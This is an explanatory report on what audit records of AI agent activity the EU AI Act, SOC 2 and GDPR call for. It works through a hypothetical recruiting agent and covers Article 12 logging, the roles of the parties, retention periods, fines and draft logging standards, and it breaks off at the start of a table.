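# Audit Records of AI Agent Activity under the EU AI Act, SOC 2 and GDPR

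## Agent actions, audit records and the three sets of rules

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of steps, including calls to outside tools, with little human direction at each step. A company might use one to sort an inbox, pay invoices or screen job applications. Because the agent reads and changes data, the company may later have to show what the agent did, for whom and under what control. Companies usually show this with audit records, which are structured entries that each describe one event in the agent's activity.

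Three sets of rules shape those records for businesses that sell or use agents in the European Union. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate products. SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an American type of audit report that a company commissions to show customers that its controls work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. None of the three was written specifically for agents, so businesses often have to infer the requirements for an agent's records from more general wording.

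### From instruction to result

Suppose vendor V sells a recruiting agent that runs on an AI model from company M. Employer E uses the agent for vacancy R-77, which has 120 applicants. The agent proposes rejecting applicant A-1042. A recruiter at E approves the proposal, and the agent then updates the applicant database and sends the rejection email.

The work begins with a model call, in which V's software sends M's model text containing the recruiter's instruction, the criteria for the vacancy and a list of the tools available to the agent. The model may respond with ordinary prose, such as an assessment of a CV, or with a request in a fixed format, such as a request to open the file of A-1042. The model cannot access the database itself, so V's software reads the request and carries it out. A request by the agent to another program, such as a database query or an email, is called a tool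 call. V's software includes the result in the next model call, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the software halts it.

Tool calls distinguish an agent from a program that only writes text. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, finds broad agreement that an agent must be able to receive input from its environment and take actions that may affect it.

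Some runs also involve delegation, in which a principal or agent passes a task, and the authority to do it, to another agent. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here employer E. V's agent might delegate certificate checks to a second agent that exists for only a few seconds. For human approval, the software stops before a consequential action and waits for a person's decision. In E's process, this is the only step between proposing a rejection and carrying it out.

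### Why an application log may not show who was responsible

Programmers write application logs mainly to find faults. An entry for the email to A-1042 might contain the time, the name of the email service, a status code and the duration in milliseconds. A developer can use these details to work out why an email failed to send. The entry doesn't show whether a recruiter approved the rejection, which recruiter it was, or what was on the screen at the time.

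User accounts can also obscure who made a change. If the agent works through one shared service account, the database log records every change under the same name, whoever gave the instruction. If the agent uses the recruiter's login, the log names her as the author of changes she may never have seen. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe the need to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". They cite the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, which argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user.

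The entries are also scattered. M's servers may hold a trace of the model call, V's servers a record of the tool call, E's database the change of status, and an email company the record of delivery. Unless the entries share a value, an investigator has to match them by time, which is guesswork when the agent is working through 120 applicants at once.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* argues that standard logging captures tool calls, delegation and model responses well enough, but that whoever controls the server can edit the log without detection. Its writer is developing a product that signs agent logs, which may explain the emphasis, but the point is sound and compatible with the complaint about missing content. A log can contain every step of the run and still have nothing that ties the email to the approval, and an organisation that adds this link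 still has to show that nobody altered the log.

An organisation may not have the missing information anywhere else. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who could have made a decision, but not whether a named person with the authority to reject A-1042 did so.

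### Event, audit record and audit trail

An event is a change of state or circumstance that a system can log. Examples are the opening of A-1042's file, the proposal, the approval, the database update and the email. An audit record is a structured entry that describes one event. It has fixed fields, such as time, actor and action, which a person or a program can search. An audit trail is the ordered set of audit records from which someone can reconstruct a course of events.

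The order and completeness of the records matter as much as the content of any one of them. If the approval record for A-1042 is missing, the remaining four look as if the agent rejected the applicant on its own. More generally, Bengio and colleagues write that an agent's trail has to cover an extended chain of decisions and actions, whereas a log for a simpler AI system might need only the model's output.

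The European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to assess in cases such as hiring. Even a complete audit trail, with the criteria and CV that went into the model and the proposal that came out, cannot establish that the model weighed the CV fairly.

Several other documents resemble an audit trail or have names that suggest one. A chat transcript contains the text exchanged between a user and the agent. E's recruiter may have typed one sentence and clicked a button 120 times, so the transcript could be almost empty. It might also include the agent's statement that it had sent an email, which does not prove that the email was sent.

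A debugging trace is the closest thing to an audit record, and the same software may produce both. The trace records a run in fine technical detail, including full model inputs, timings and errors. But developers may keep traces for only a sample of runs, delete them after a few days and change their format with the next release. A trace may also copy whole CVs, which contain far more personal data than anyone needs to see who approved what.

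Technical documentation under the AI Act describes a product. Under Article 11, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to assess this. V would write it for the recruiting agent as a whole, and A-1042 would not appear in it.

The GDPR's register is an inventory of activities, but it is the easiest to confuse with an audit trail because Article 30 calls it "records of processing activities". E's register would list recruitment as an activity, with its purpose, the categories of people and data involved, the recipients and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasure. One entry could cover all 120 applicants for R-77 and the applicants for every other vacancy.

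### A product law, an attestation and a data law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It uses the procedures of EU product safety law, including conformity assessment before sale, the CE mark and monitoring afterwards, to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Its most extensive duties, including logging, apply to high-risk systems. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise those systems. The AI Office within the European Commission supervises, among other things, general-purpose AI models such as M's.

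The Act does not define "AI agent". The European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model sufficient to cover agents, though it calls its thinking preliminary. An agent that counts as high-risk because of its use, as in recruitment, comes under the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed that date from 2 August 2026. The example of V and E treats those duties as if they already applied.

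According to TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)*, SOC 2 is a voluntary standard. It is not a law, but commercial pressure can make it hard to avoid. Pierce (2026), an auditor, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that most companies selling online software get asked for a report during the sales process. An independent firm of certified public accountants examines the company's controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A committee of the American accounting body AICPA issues the criteria. The current set, AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), dates from 2017, and the committee revised its explanatory points in 2022.

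According to the table *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a SOC 2 auditor gives an opinion on whether controls provided reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements. This is narrower than an opinion on whether the company is safe. A type 2 report covers both the design of the controls and how they operated over a period. It contains management's description of the system, management's written assertion, and the auditor's opinion with the tests and their results. The report is restricted to the company and to parties who know enough about the system to interpret it, such as customers, business partners and some regulators.

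Oversight of SOC 2 falls on the accountants, and no public authority enforces it against the companies that commission the reports. According to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA sets the professional standards, can act against its own members and refers unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy. The same page carries a notice that the AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. A customer who relies on V's report therefore also relies on the quality of V's auditor.

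The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data whether an AI agent, other software or a person using a filing system handles them. Its accountability principle requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. Independent national data protection authorities enforce the law, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as the European Union reworded it in July 2026, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions, on correcting bias and on supervised test environments. The GDPR therefore applies to a log that V's agent keeps because of the AI Act as soon as an entry relates to an identifiable person such as A-1042.

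Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This expert advice goes further than any of the three sets of rules, and following it is good practice rather than a legal duty.

### Who holds which role

Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. V is the provider of the recruiting agent and E is its deployer. M is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, so it has separate duties.

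The GDPR instead divides parties into controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. E decides to collect applications and what to do with them, so E is the controller and V is its processor. M becomes a further processor if applicants' data reach its servers. If V runs M's model on V's own machines, M may never handle the data, in which case it has neither role.

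In a SOC 2 examination, the service organisation is the company whose controls the report describes, in this case V. Its customers are "user entities". M is a subservice organisation if V depends on M's controls to keep its promises to customers. In that case, V's management can include M's controls in the description or carve them out.

| Party | AI Act | SOC 2 examination of V | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
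| Company M | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Subservice organisation, if V depends on its controls | Further processor, if applicants' data reach it |
| Vendor V | Provider of a high-risk system | Service organisation | Processor |
| Employer E | Deployer | User entity | Controller |
| Recruiter | Person to whom E assigns human oversight | Member of a user entity's staff | Acts under E's authority |
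| Applicant A-1042 | Person whom E must inform about the system's use | No formal role | Data subject, the person whom the data concern |

The columns do not match: E answers to A-1042 for the use of her data, but much of the evidence comes from software that V designed. A SOC 2 report can give E some confidence in V's controls, but E must itself establish whether its recruiter read the application before approving the rejection, because the report will not show this. Article 26 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to keep the logs it controls, and to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, E must also use the information V supplies about the system to carry it out.

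All this assumes that V's agent is high-risk, which is a fairly safe assumption. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples for classifying systems, counts a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even where recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. A proposal to reject a candidate seems at least as influential. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* likewise advises employers that having a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification. Human involvement counts only as a sign that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work.

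The European Commission exempts systems that only acknowledge applications by email or schedule interviews, since these do not influence who gets the job. V probably could not claim this exemption for its agent's emailing step, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which here includes selecting candidates.

Under the AI Act, a deployer may take on a provider's obligations after the sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, list three ways this can happen. E would take on these obligations if it put its own name on V's agent, or if it modified the agent substantially and the agent remained high-risk. It would also do so if it put a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use, for example by buying a general office assistant whose maker had clearly excluded recruitment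 and using it to screen CVs. If the maker's terms of service excluded such uses but its sales materials promoted them, the Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk from the start.

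## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

The AI Act's logging duty applies to high-risk AI systems, whether or not they are agents. A CV-ranking model must be able to produce logs even if it calls no tools, while the duty does not cover an agent that books meeting rooms, even if it takes hundreds of steps a day. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess certain systems before sale. The code carries no logging duty.

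### Whether an agent is high-risk

Article 6 defines two categories of high-risk AI. The first is AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices. The second is systems whose intended purpose falls within a use listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas including biometrics, education and employment. V's recruiting agent falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruiting or selecting people, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

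The European Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026 define "evaluate" to include any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential that appreciably influences the decision. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but V would need a good reason to depart from the Commission's interpretation.

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt some Annex III systems. Besides the narrow, preparatory and improving tasks already mentioned, the exemption covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment.

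In the Commission's view, a tool performs a narrow task if it checks a lawyer's bar number against the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", or if it organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. A system that produces a specific recommendation on a case does more than prepare for an assessment. V's agent produces such a recommendation when it proposes rejecting A-1042.

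The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as reliability or performance at work. V's agent would probably be ruled out for this reason too, because estimating from A-1042's CV how well she would do the job is almost certainly profiling. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement.

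The European Commission assesses several systems as one when they jointly influence an individual decision, and it expressly includes agentic systems that work through linked actions. A component stays outside only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the case. If a failed certificate check can lead to a rejection, V's second agent, which performs those checks, is part of the high-risk system and not a separate, exempt one, even though on its own it resembles the bar-register tool. By inference, V's logging then has to cover that agent as well.

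A provider that relies on the exemption has no duties under Article 12, but it must document its assessment before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council kept it and simplified the procedure. E can therefore look up a recruiting tool before buying it and see whether its provider has claimed the exemption. If the provider has, E has no reason under the Act to expect logs.

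### A general office agent that starts screening applicants

Suppose a recruiter at company E starts using company W's general office agent to screen job applications. If W clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, E can become the provider under Article 25 by modifying the agent's intended purpose, which would make E responsible for the logging. If W presented the agent as suitable for almost any office task and didn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. W would then have to build in the logging.

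How much E must do to "modify" the purpose is unsettled. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose, as a separate concept. A recruiter who pastes in three CVs has arguably misused W's agent without changing its purpose. That argument is much weaker if E writes screening criteria into the agent's standing instructions and connects it to the applicant database. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify what counts as modifying the purpose.

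If E does become the provider, it must make the agent comply with Article 12 even though W controls the software. Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and technical access. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. W's exclusion of high-risk use would therefore move the logging duty to E and free W from having to help. If W's agent keeps only a chat history, E would in practice have to build its own logging around the tool calls or stop using the agent for screening.

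### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

Article 12(1), as published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The system itself must be able to make the record, so a spreadsheet in which the recruiter notes her decisions does not meet this requirement. The logging capability must survive updates, but V does not have to keep every entry for the system's lifetime under this paragraph, because other articles govern storage.

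Paragraph 1 does not expressly require anyone to turn logging on. But Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so if V's instructions tell E to leave logging on, E may not disable it. The articles on storage and monitoring also make little sense without logs, so a provider that shipped the feature switched off and never mentioned it would have a weak argument that it had complied.

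Paragraph 2 sets the standard for content, which is a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Traceability here means the ability to reconstruct from records how the system was functioning. The logging must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
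- letting the deployer monitor its operation

The paragraph does not list any events, so V has to work them out.

Paragraph 3 does list minimum content, but only for remote biometric identification. Such systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as faces with a reference database. They must be able to record:

- the start and end date and time of each use
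- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

None of this applies to V's agent. Even if E added a step comparing an applicant's face with her passport photo, the European Commission would class that as verification of a claimed identity, which is outside the category. V may have good reasons to log times and reviewers' names, but paragraph 3 does not require it to.

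### Events for the recruiting agent

The middle column of the table below is inference from the purposes in paragraph 2. Another provider could reasonably choose a somewhat different set.

| Purpose in Article 12(2) | Events V's agent should be able to log (inferred) | Question they help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a possible risk | Every proposal and the criteria applied; refused tool calls; attempts to open files outside R-77 | Does the agent disadvantage a group of applicants or exceed its task? |
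| Identifying a possible substantial modification | Changes to the model, standing instructions, criteria, tools or permissions | Is this still the system that V assessed? |
| Monitoring by provider V | Output of each screening stage; delegations and their results; tool failures; recruiters' corrections | Where do errors start, and how often? |
| Monitoring by deployer E | Proposals, approvals and refusals; database updates; emails; halts | Is the agent working as V's instructions describe? |

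In Article 79, "risk" means risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The most obvious risk from a recruiting agent is discrimination, which a single rejection seldom reveals. Detecting it requires comparing the agent's proposals for all 120 applicants, including those it put forward, so a log of rejections alone would be of little use.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page sets out the Act's definition of a substantial modification. It is a change after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. With an agent, such a change may come from outside V's own code. M may replace its model, or an administrator at E may connect a new tool. Unless each run's records identify the versions in use, V cannot tell whether a rise in rejections came from a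 new model or from a different group of applicants.

For post-market monitoring, Article 72 requires V to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, which is a fairly direct reason to log delegation. V also needs to log intermediate results, because a log of only the final score would not show where an error began. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts information from a CV, turns it into numbers, scores the candidate and produces a shortlist for a person to review. If the extraction step misses A-1042's degree, every later step may work correctly and still lead to a wrong rejection.

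Punzi and colleagues, who developed their compliance questions with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, also point out that a provider using another company's model may lack information it needs to show compliance. V is still responsible in that case. Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring V and M to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that V needs. V could use that agreement to require M to give notice of model changes and supply an identifier for each model call.

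### Whether Article 12 requires a record of every step

The stronger claim that Article 12 requires a record of every step an agent takes depends on several premises, some less sound than others.

The EU AI Act's logging requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not cover every agent. V's agent is high-risk, but the one that books meeting rooms is not.

The wording of Article 12 requires only that a high-risk system be able to produce logs. Read together with the duties to follow instructions, keep logs and monitor the system, it implies that a high-risk agent must produce them in practice.

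Article 12 would require a log of every step only if every step counted as an "event". The Act does not define the word, and developers divide an agent's work into steps in different ways. A step might be a tool call, a model call or a passage of text the model generates while working towards an answer. A broad reading of "event" could include all of these, but Article 12 does not require that reading.

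The claim fails because paragraph 2 covers only events relevant to its stated purposes, and that limit would be pointless if every event qualified. When V's agent retries a calendar search after a timeout or reformats a date, the step is usually irrelevant to risk or performance. Paragraph 3 also shows that the legislators could prescribe the content of a log when they wanted to.

The main counterargument is that a step's relevance may become clear only later. An early search can determine which documents the agent reads, and this can affect a proposal twenty steps on. A provider that discards "irrelevant" steps as they happen has to guess which ones will matter. This is a good reason to log every tool call that reads or changes applicant data, every model output that feeds into a proposal, and every delegation. For a recruiting agent, those entries could cover most of a run. They would still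 leave out many intermediate steps, and V would not have to copy the whole CV into each entry.

V will have to make this judgement largely alone. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need outside assessment before sale, so V assesses its own logging. V also has no harmonised standard for logging to follow, and following one would give it a legal presumption of compliance. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (European Parliament's research service, 2026) reports that the only harmonised standard published by October 2026 concerned quality management, and that the others were still in development. V would be wise to record in its technical documentation why it logs some events and leaves out others.

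### Separate duties that rely on the logs

Several other articles deal with logs or depend on them. Their duties fall on different parties and concern different material, though people often confuse them with one another.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | V | Explain in the instructions, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 18 | V | Keep technical and quality documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market |
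| 19 | V | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| 21 | V | Give a competent authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(5) | E | Monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents |
| 26(6) | E | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| 72 | V | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance |
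| 73 | V | Report serious incidents |
| 86 | E | Explain certain decisions to the people affected |

The log of A-1042's application is an operating log, so it must be kept for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 18 requires V to keep the technical documentation for ten years, including the test logs from its validation of the system, but that period does not apply to operating logs.

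The duties in Articles 19 and 26(6) depend on who controls the logs, but the Act does not define control. If V hosts the agent, V controls most of the entries, and E controls its own database log and whatever it exports. If E runs V's software on its own servers, the position is roughly reversed, and V may depend on E for monitoring data. If both companies can retrieve and delete the same entries, both probably have to keep them. M has no duty under either article to keep its traces of the model calls, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruiting system. V should therefore keep its own record of what it needs from each model call.

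Article 21 gives access to authorities, not applicants. It applies to providers, but Article 26(12) separately requires deployers to cooperate with authorities. Under Article 77, which the European Parliament and Council reworded in 2026, a public body that enforces equality law can also ask the market surveillance authority for documentation, and that authority can obtain it from V or E. If A-1042 complained of discrimination, an equality body might obtain E's logs this way.

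### Monitoring, incidents and explanations

Under Article 26(5), the deployer of a high-risk agent must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After identifying a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

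A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, the kind of incident a recruiting agent is most likely to cause. Under Article 73, V must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after V or, where applicable, E becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

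V must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article does not mention log deletion, but V should suspend routine deletion of the relevant entries because losing them could make the cause impossible to establish.

The reporting route changes if the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the agent. If M sold its own recruiting agent, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Office could also order M to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order could last well beyond six months.

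Article 86 gives A-1042 the right to ask E for a clear and meaningful explanation of the agent's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if no other EU law already provides it. Article 86 does not require any particular record, but E would struggle to answer her without the criteria, the agent's proposal and the recruiter's reasons. An event log may not contain the recruiter's reasons.

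### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13, 18, 19, 21 and 26. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including V's agent, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under Annex I. The Omnibus did not change the wording of these six articles or of Articles 73 and 86. In Article 72, it replaced only the paragraph on the monitoring plan. The Commission must now issue guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

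Articles 72, 73 and 86 are outside Chapter III, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes V's agent high-risk does not apply until December 2027. V and E therefore probably have no duties under these articles before then, although the Omnibus does not make this explicit.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to a recital, what counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If V lawfully sold its first copy in October 2027 and left the design alone, E could buy another copy in 2029 and neither company would have logging duties under the Act. An agent could lose this exemption quickly, because a new underlying model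 may well count as a significant change, a term the Act does not define. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The logging duty could become narrower for AI in regulated products. The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2028, which does not match the regulation.) The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements, including logging requirements, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

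### Fines

A provider that breaches Articles 12, 13, 18, 19 or 21, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited practices, not logging failures.

The lower figure is the limit for small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps". Orrick describes these as companies that have outgrown the smaller category but employ fewer than 750 people and meet a limit on turnover or assets. V's maximum fine would be €60 million if it were a large company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €3 million if it were a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million.

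Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This could apply if V removed unfavourable entries from a log before handing it over. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are not on the list for the €15 million tier, so penalties for breaching them depend mainly on national law. However, for the systems it supervises, the AI Office can apply the €15 million tier to a breach of any applicable provision of the Act.

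## What the draft European and ISO logging standards specify

Article 12 leaves V to work out which events its recruiting agent should log, and two draft standards offer a method. prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers logging for the purposes of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers the logging of AI systems in general. V can use both as guidance, but following them gives it no legal protection while they remain drafts.

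### Presumption of conformity

The AI Act does not require anyone to follow a standard, but Article 40 creates an incentive to do so. If the European Commission has requested a standard to support the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Without the presumption, V has to demonstrate for itself that its logging satisfies Article 12.

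According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption of conformity applies to Articles 9 to 15, and only as far as the standard, or the part of it a provider follows, covers them. The duties to keep logs are in Articles 19 and 26(6), so V could follow a logging standard completely and still have to justify its retention period separately.

A standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has published a decision on it in the Official Journal, as happened with EN 18286, the standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision was published. A provider that adopted EN 18286 in August therefore had no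 presumption of conformity until 14 October.

### Status in December 2026

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and the European text the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body, dates that enquiry from 28 May to 27 July. Public catalogues show no later stage for either text. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, for example, still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

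The catalogue entry for CEN's draft gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. If the Commission then took as long as it did with EN 18286, V would gain the presumption in mid-August 2027, less than four months before its duties begin on 2 December. That is too late to start designing a logging system, so V would do better to build on the drafts now and allow for changes, especially to the European text, which may be revised after comments from the enquiry.

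Companies outside the drafting committees have a limited view of the work. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop these texts, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Reading the full drafts also costs money. DIN, the German standards body, sells the European draft from €90.50, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the free sample ends in the first row of the first table. The free sample of ISO/IEC 24970 ends partway through clause 6.2 and comes from the November 2025 draft, which the final draft has since replaced.

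### How the two texts divide the work

According to Smith, the international standard provides the technical specification and the European standard links it to EU law. This division follows from the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. ISO/IEC 24970 describes what logs contain, how to design a logging system and what should trigger an entry. The European draft connects these specifications to the purposes in Article 12 and adds requirements for remote biometric identification.

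The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and prEN 18228 (a draft on AI risk management) as normative references, so some or all of the text of each counts as part of its own requirements. V would need these three documents as well as the European draft itself to apply it fully.

Annex ZA of the European draft matches the draft's clauses to the Act's requirements, showing what the standard covers. The presumption of conformity comes from the reference to the standard in the Official Journal, although Smith attributes it to the annex's mapping. If V followed only ISO/IEC 24970, it would not gain the presumption through the European standard, but the Commission could also cite a European edition of the ISO/IEC text.

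Neither text is likely to give every supplier's logs the same format. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal based on a 2022 draft of the Act, envisaged log formats that machines could read and check. ISO/IEC 24970 instead gives an example data structure in an informative annex, and VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, confirms that the standard imposes no fixed schema. Two recruiting tools could both conform and still use different field names, which E would have to reconcile before searching their logs together.

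### Events, including those that fail to happen

CEN's draft defines "event", a term the AI Act leaves undefined, as a change of state or circumstances over time. An event can be a single occurrence or a set of related ones, so V could treat the screening of A-1042 as one event or as several dozen.

Every tool call and model call fits this definition, but V does not have to log them all, because under the draft a log records events "according to pre-defined criteria".

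A note to the definition adds that an event can be an expected change that does not occur. This matters for an agent that waits for people and other programs. Suppose V's agent proposes rejecting A-1042 and the recruiter never responds. An ordinary log would contain only the proposal, which could mean that the recruiter ignored the request, that it never reached her, or that the logging failed. To record the missing response, V's software needs to know when to expect one, for example within two working days. If no decision arrives by then, the software logs that fact. V could do the same for a missing delivery receipt or certificate check result.

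### What traceability means in the European draft

CEN's draft takes its general definition of traceability, the ability to trace an AI system and its history, from EN 18286. It adds a note explaining that traceability in Article 12 means being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the system's automatic logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

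To check the version, an authority needs the same details that V would log to spot a substantial modification. To check the purpose, it also needs logs of what the agent was doing, which would show whether the agent kept to selecting candidates for R-77 or had begun, for example, to assess current employees for dismissal. The recruiter's handwritten notes could not fill a gap in these logs, because the account has to come from automatic logs.

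The note is narrower than many people's idea of traceability. A log could meet it without showing why the agent proposed rejecting A-1042 or whether the proposal was fair. The note also omits deployers, although one purpose of logging under Article 12 is to help them monitor the system. The draft covers that purpose elsewhere, so the note is not a complete test of V's logging.

### How the type of harm affects logging

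Under CEN's draft, a provider must choose a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. The provider must also examine the hazardous situations it has identified, meaning circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a possible source of harm. A table in the draft links the characteristics of each situation to additional requirements.

Under the first row, if any associated harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source. The remaining rows are only in the paid text.

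This row could matter a lot for recruitment. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, including economic or intangible interference that the person does not know about. Discrimination against A-1042 would therefore be a harm even if she never suspected it. It is debatable whether that harm would be irreversible. E could reconsider her application while R-77 was open, but probably could not give her the job once someone else had started. If V treats the harm as irreversible, six months of logs may not be enough, because a pattern of discrimination may emerge only after E has filled several vacancies. The draft's test depends on how long the harm takes to discover, so V would have to estimate that period and defend its estimate.

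### The groups of events to log

The contents list in DIN's edition of the European draft names five groups of events for AI systems in general:

- events that help to analyse hazardous situations relevant to whether a system presents a risk
- other events that help to analyse risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- events that indicate a potential substantial modification
- events for post-market monitoring
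- events that help the deployer to monitor operation

These groups closely follow the purposes in Article 12, except that the draft divides risk into two groups. Only the headings are free to read, so it is unclear where the boundary between those two groups lies or whether either contains a fixed list of events. The clauses on reassessing which events to log, storage and retention, log protection and privacy, and documentation and instructions for use are also free to read only as headings. A separate clause covers remote biometric identification.

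### The parts of a log entry

ISO/IEC's draft describes five parts that a log entry can have. The table applies them to the email that V's agent sends to A-1042.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
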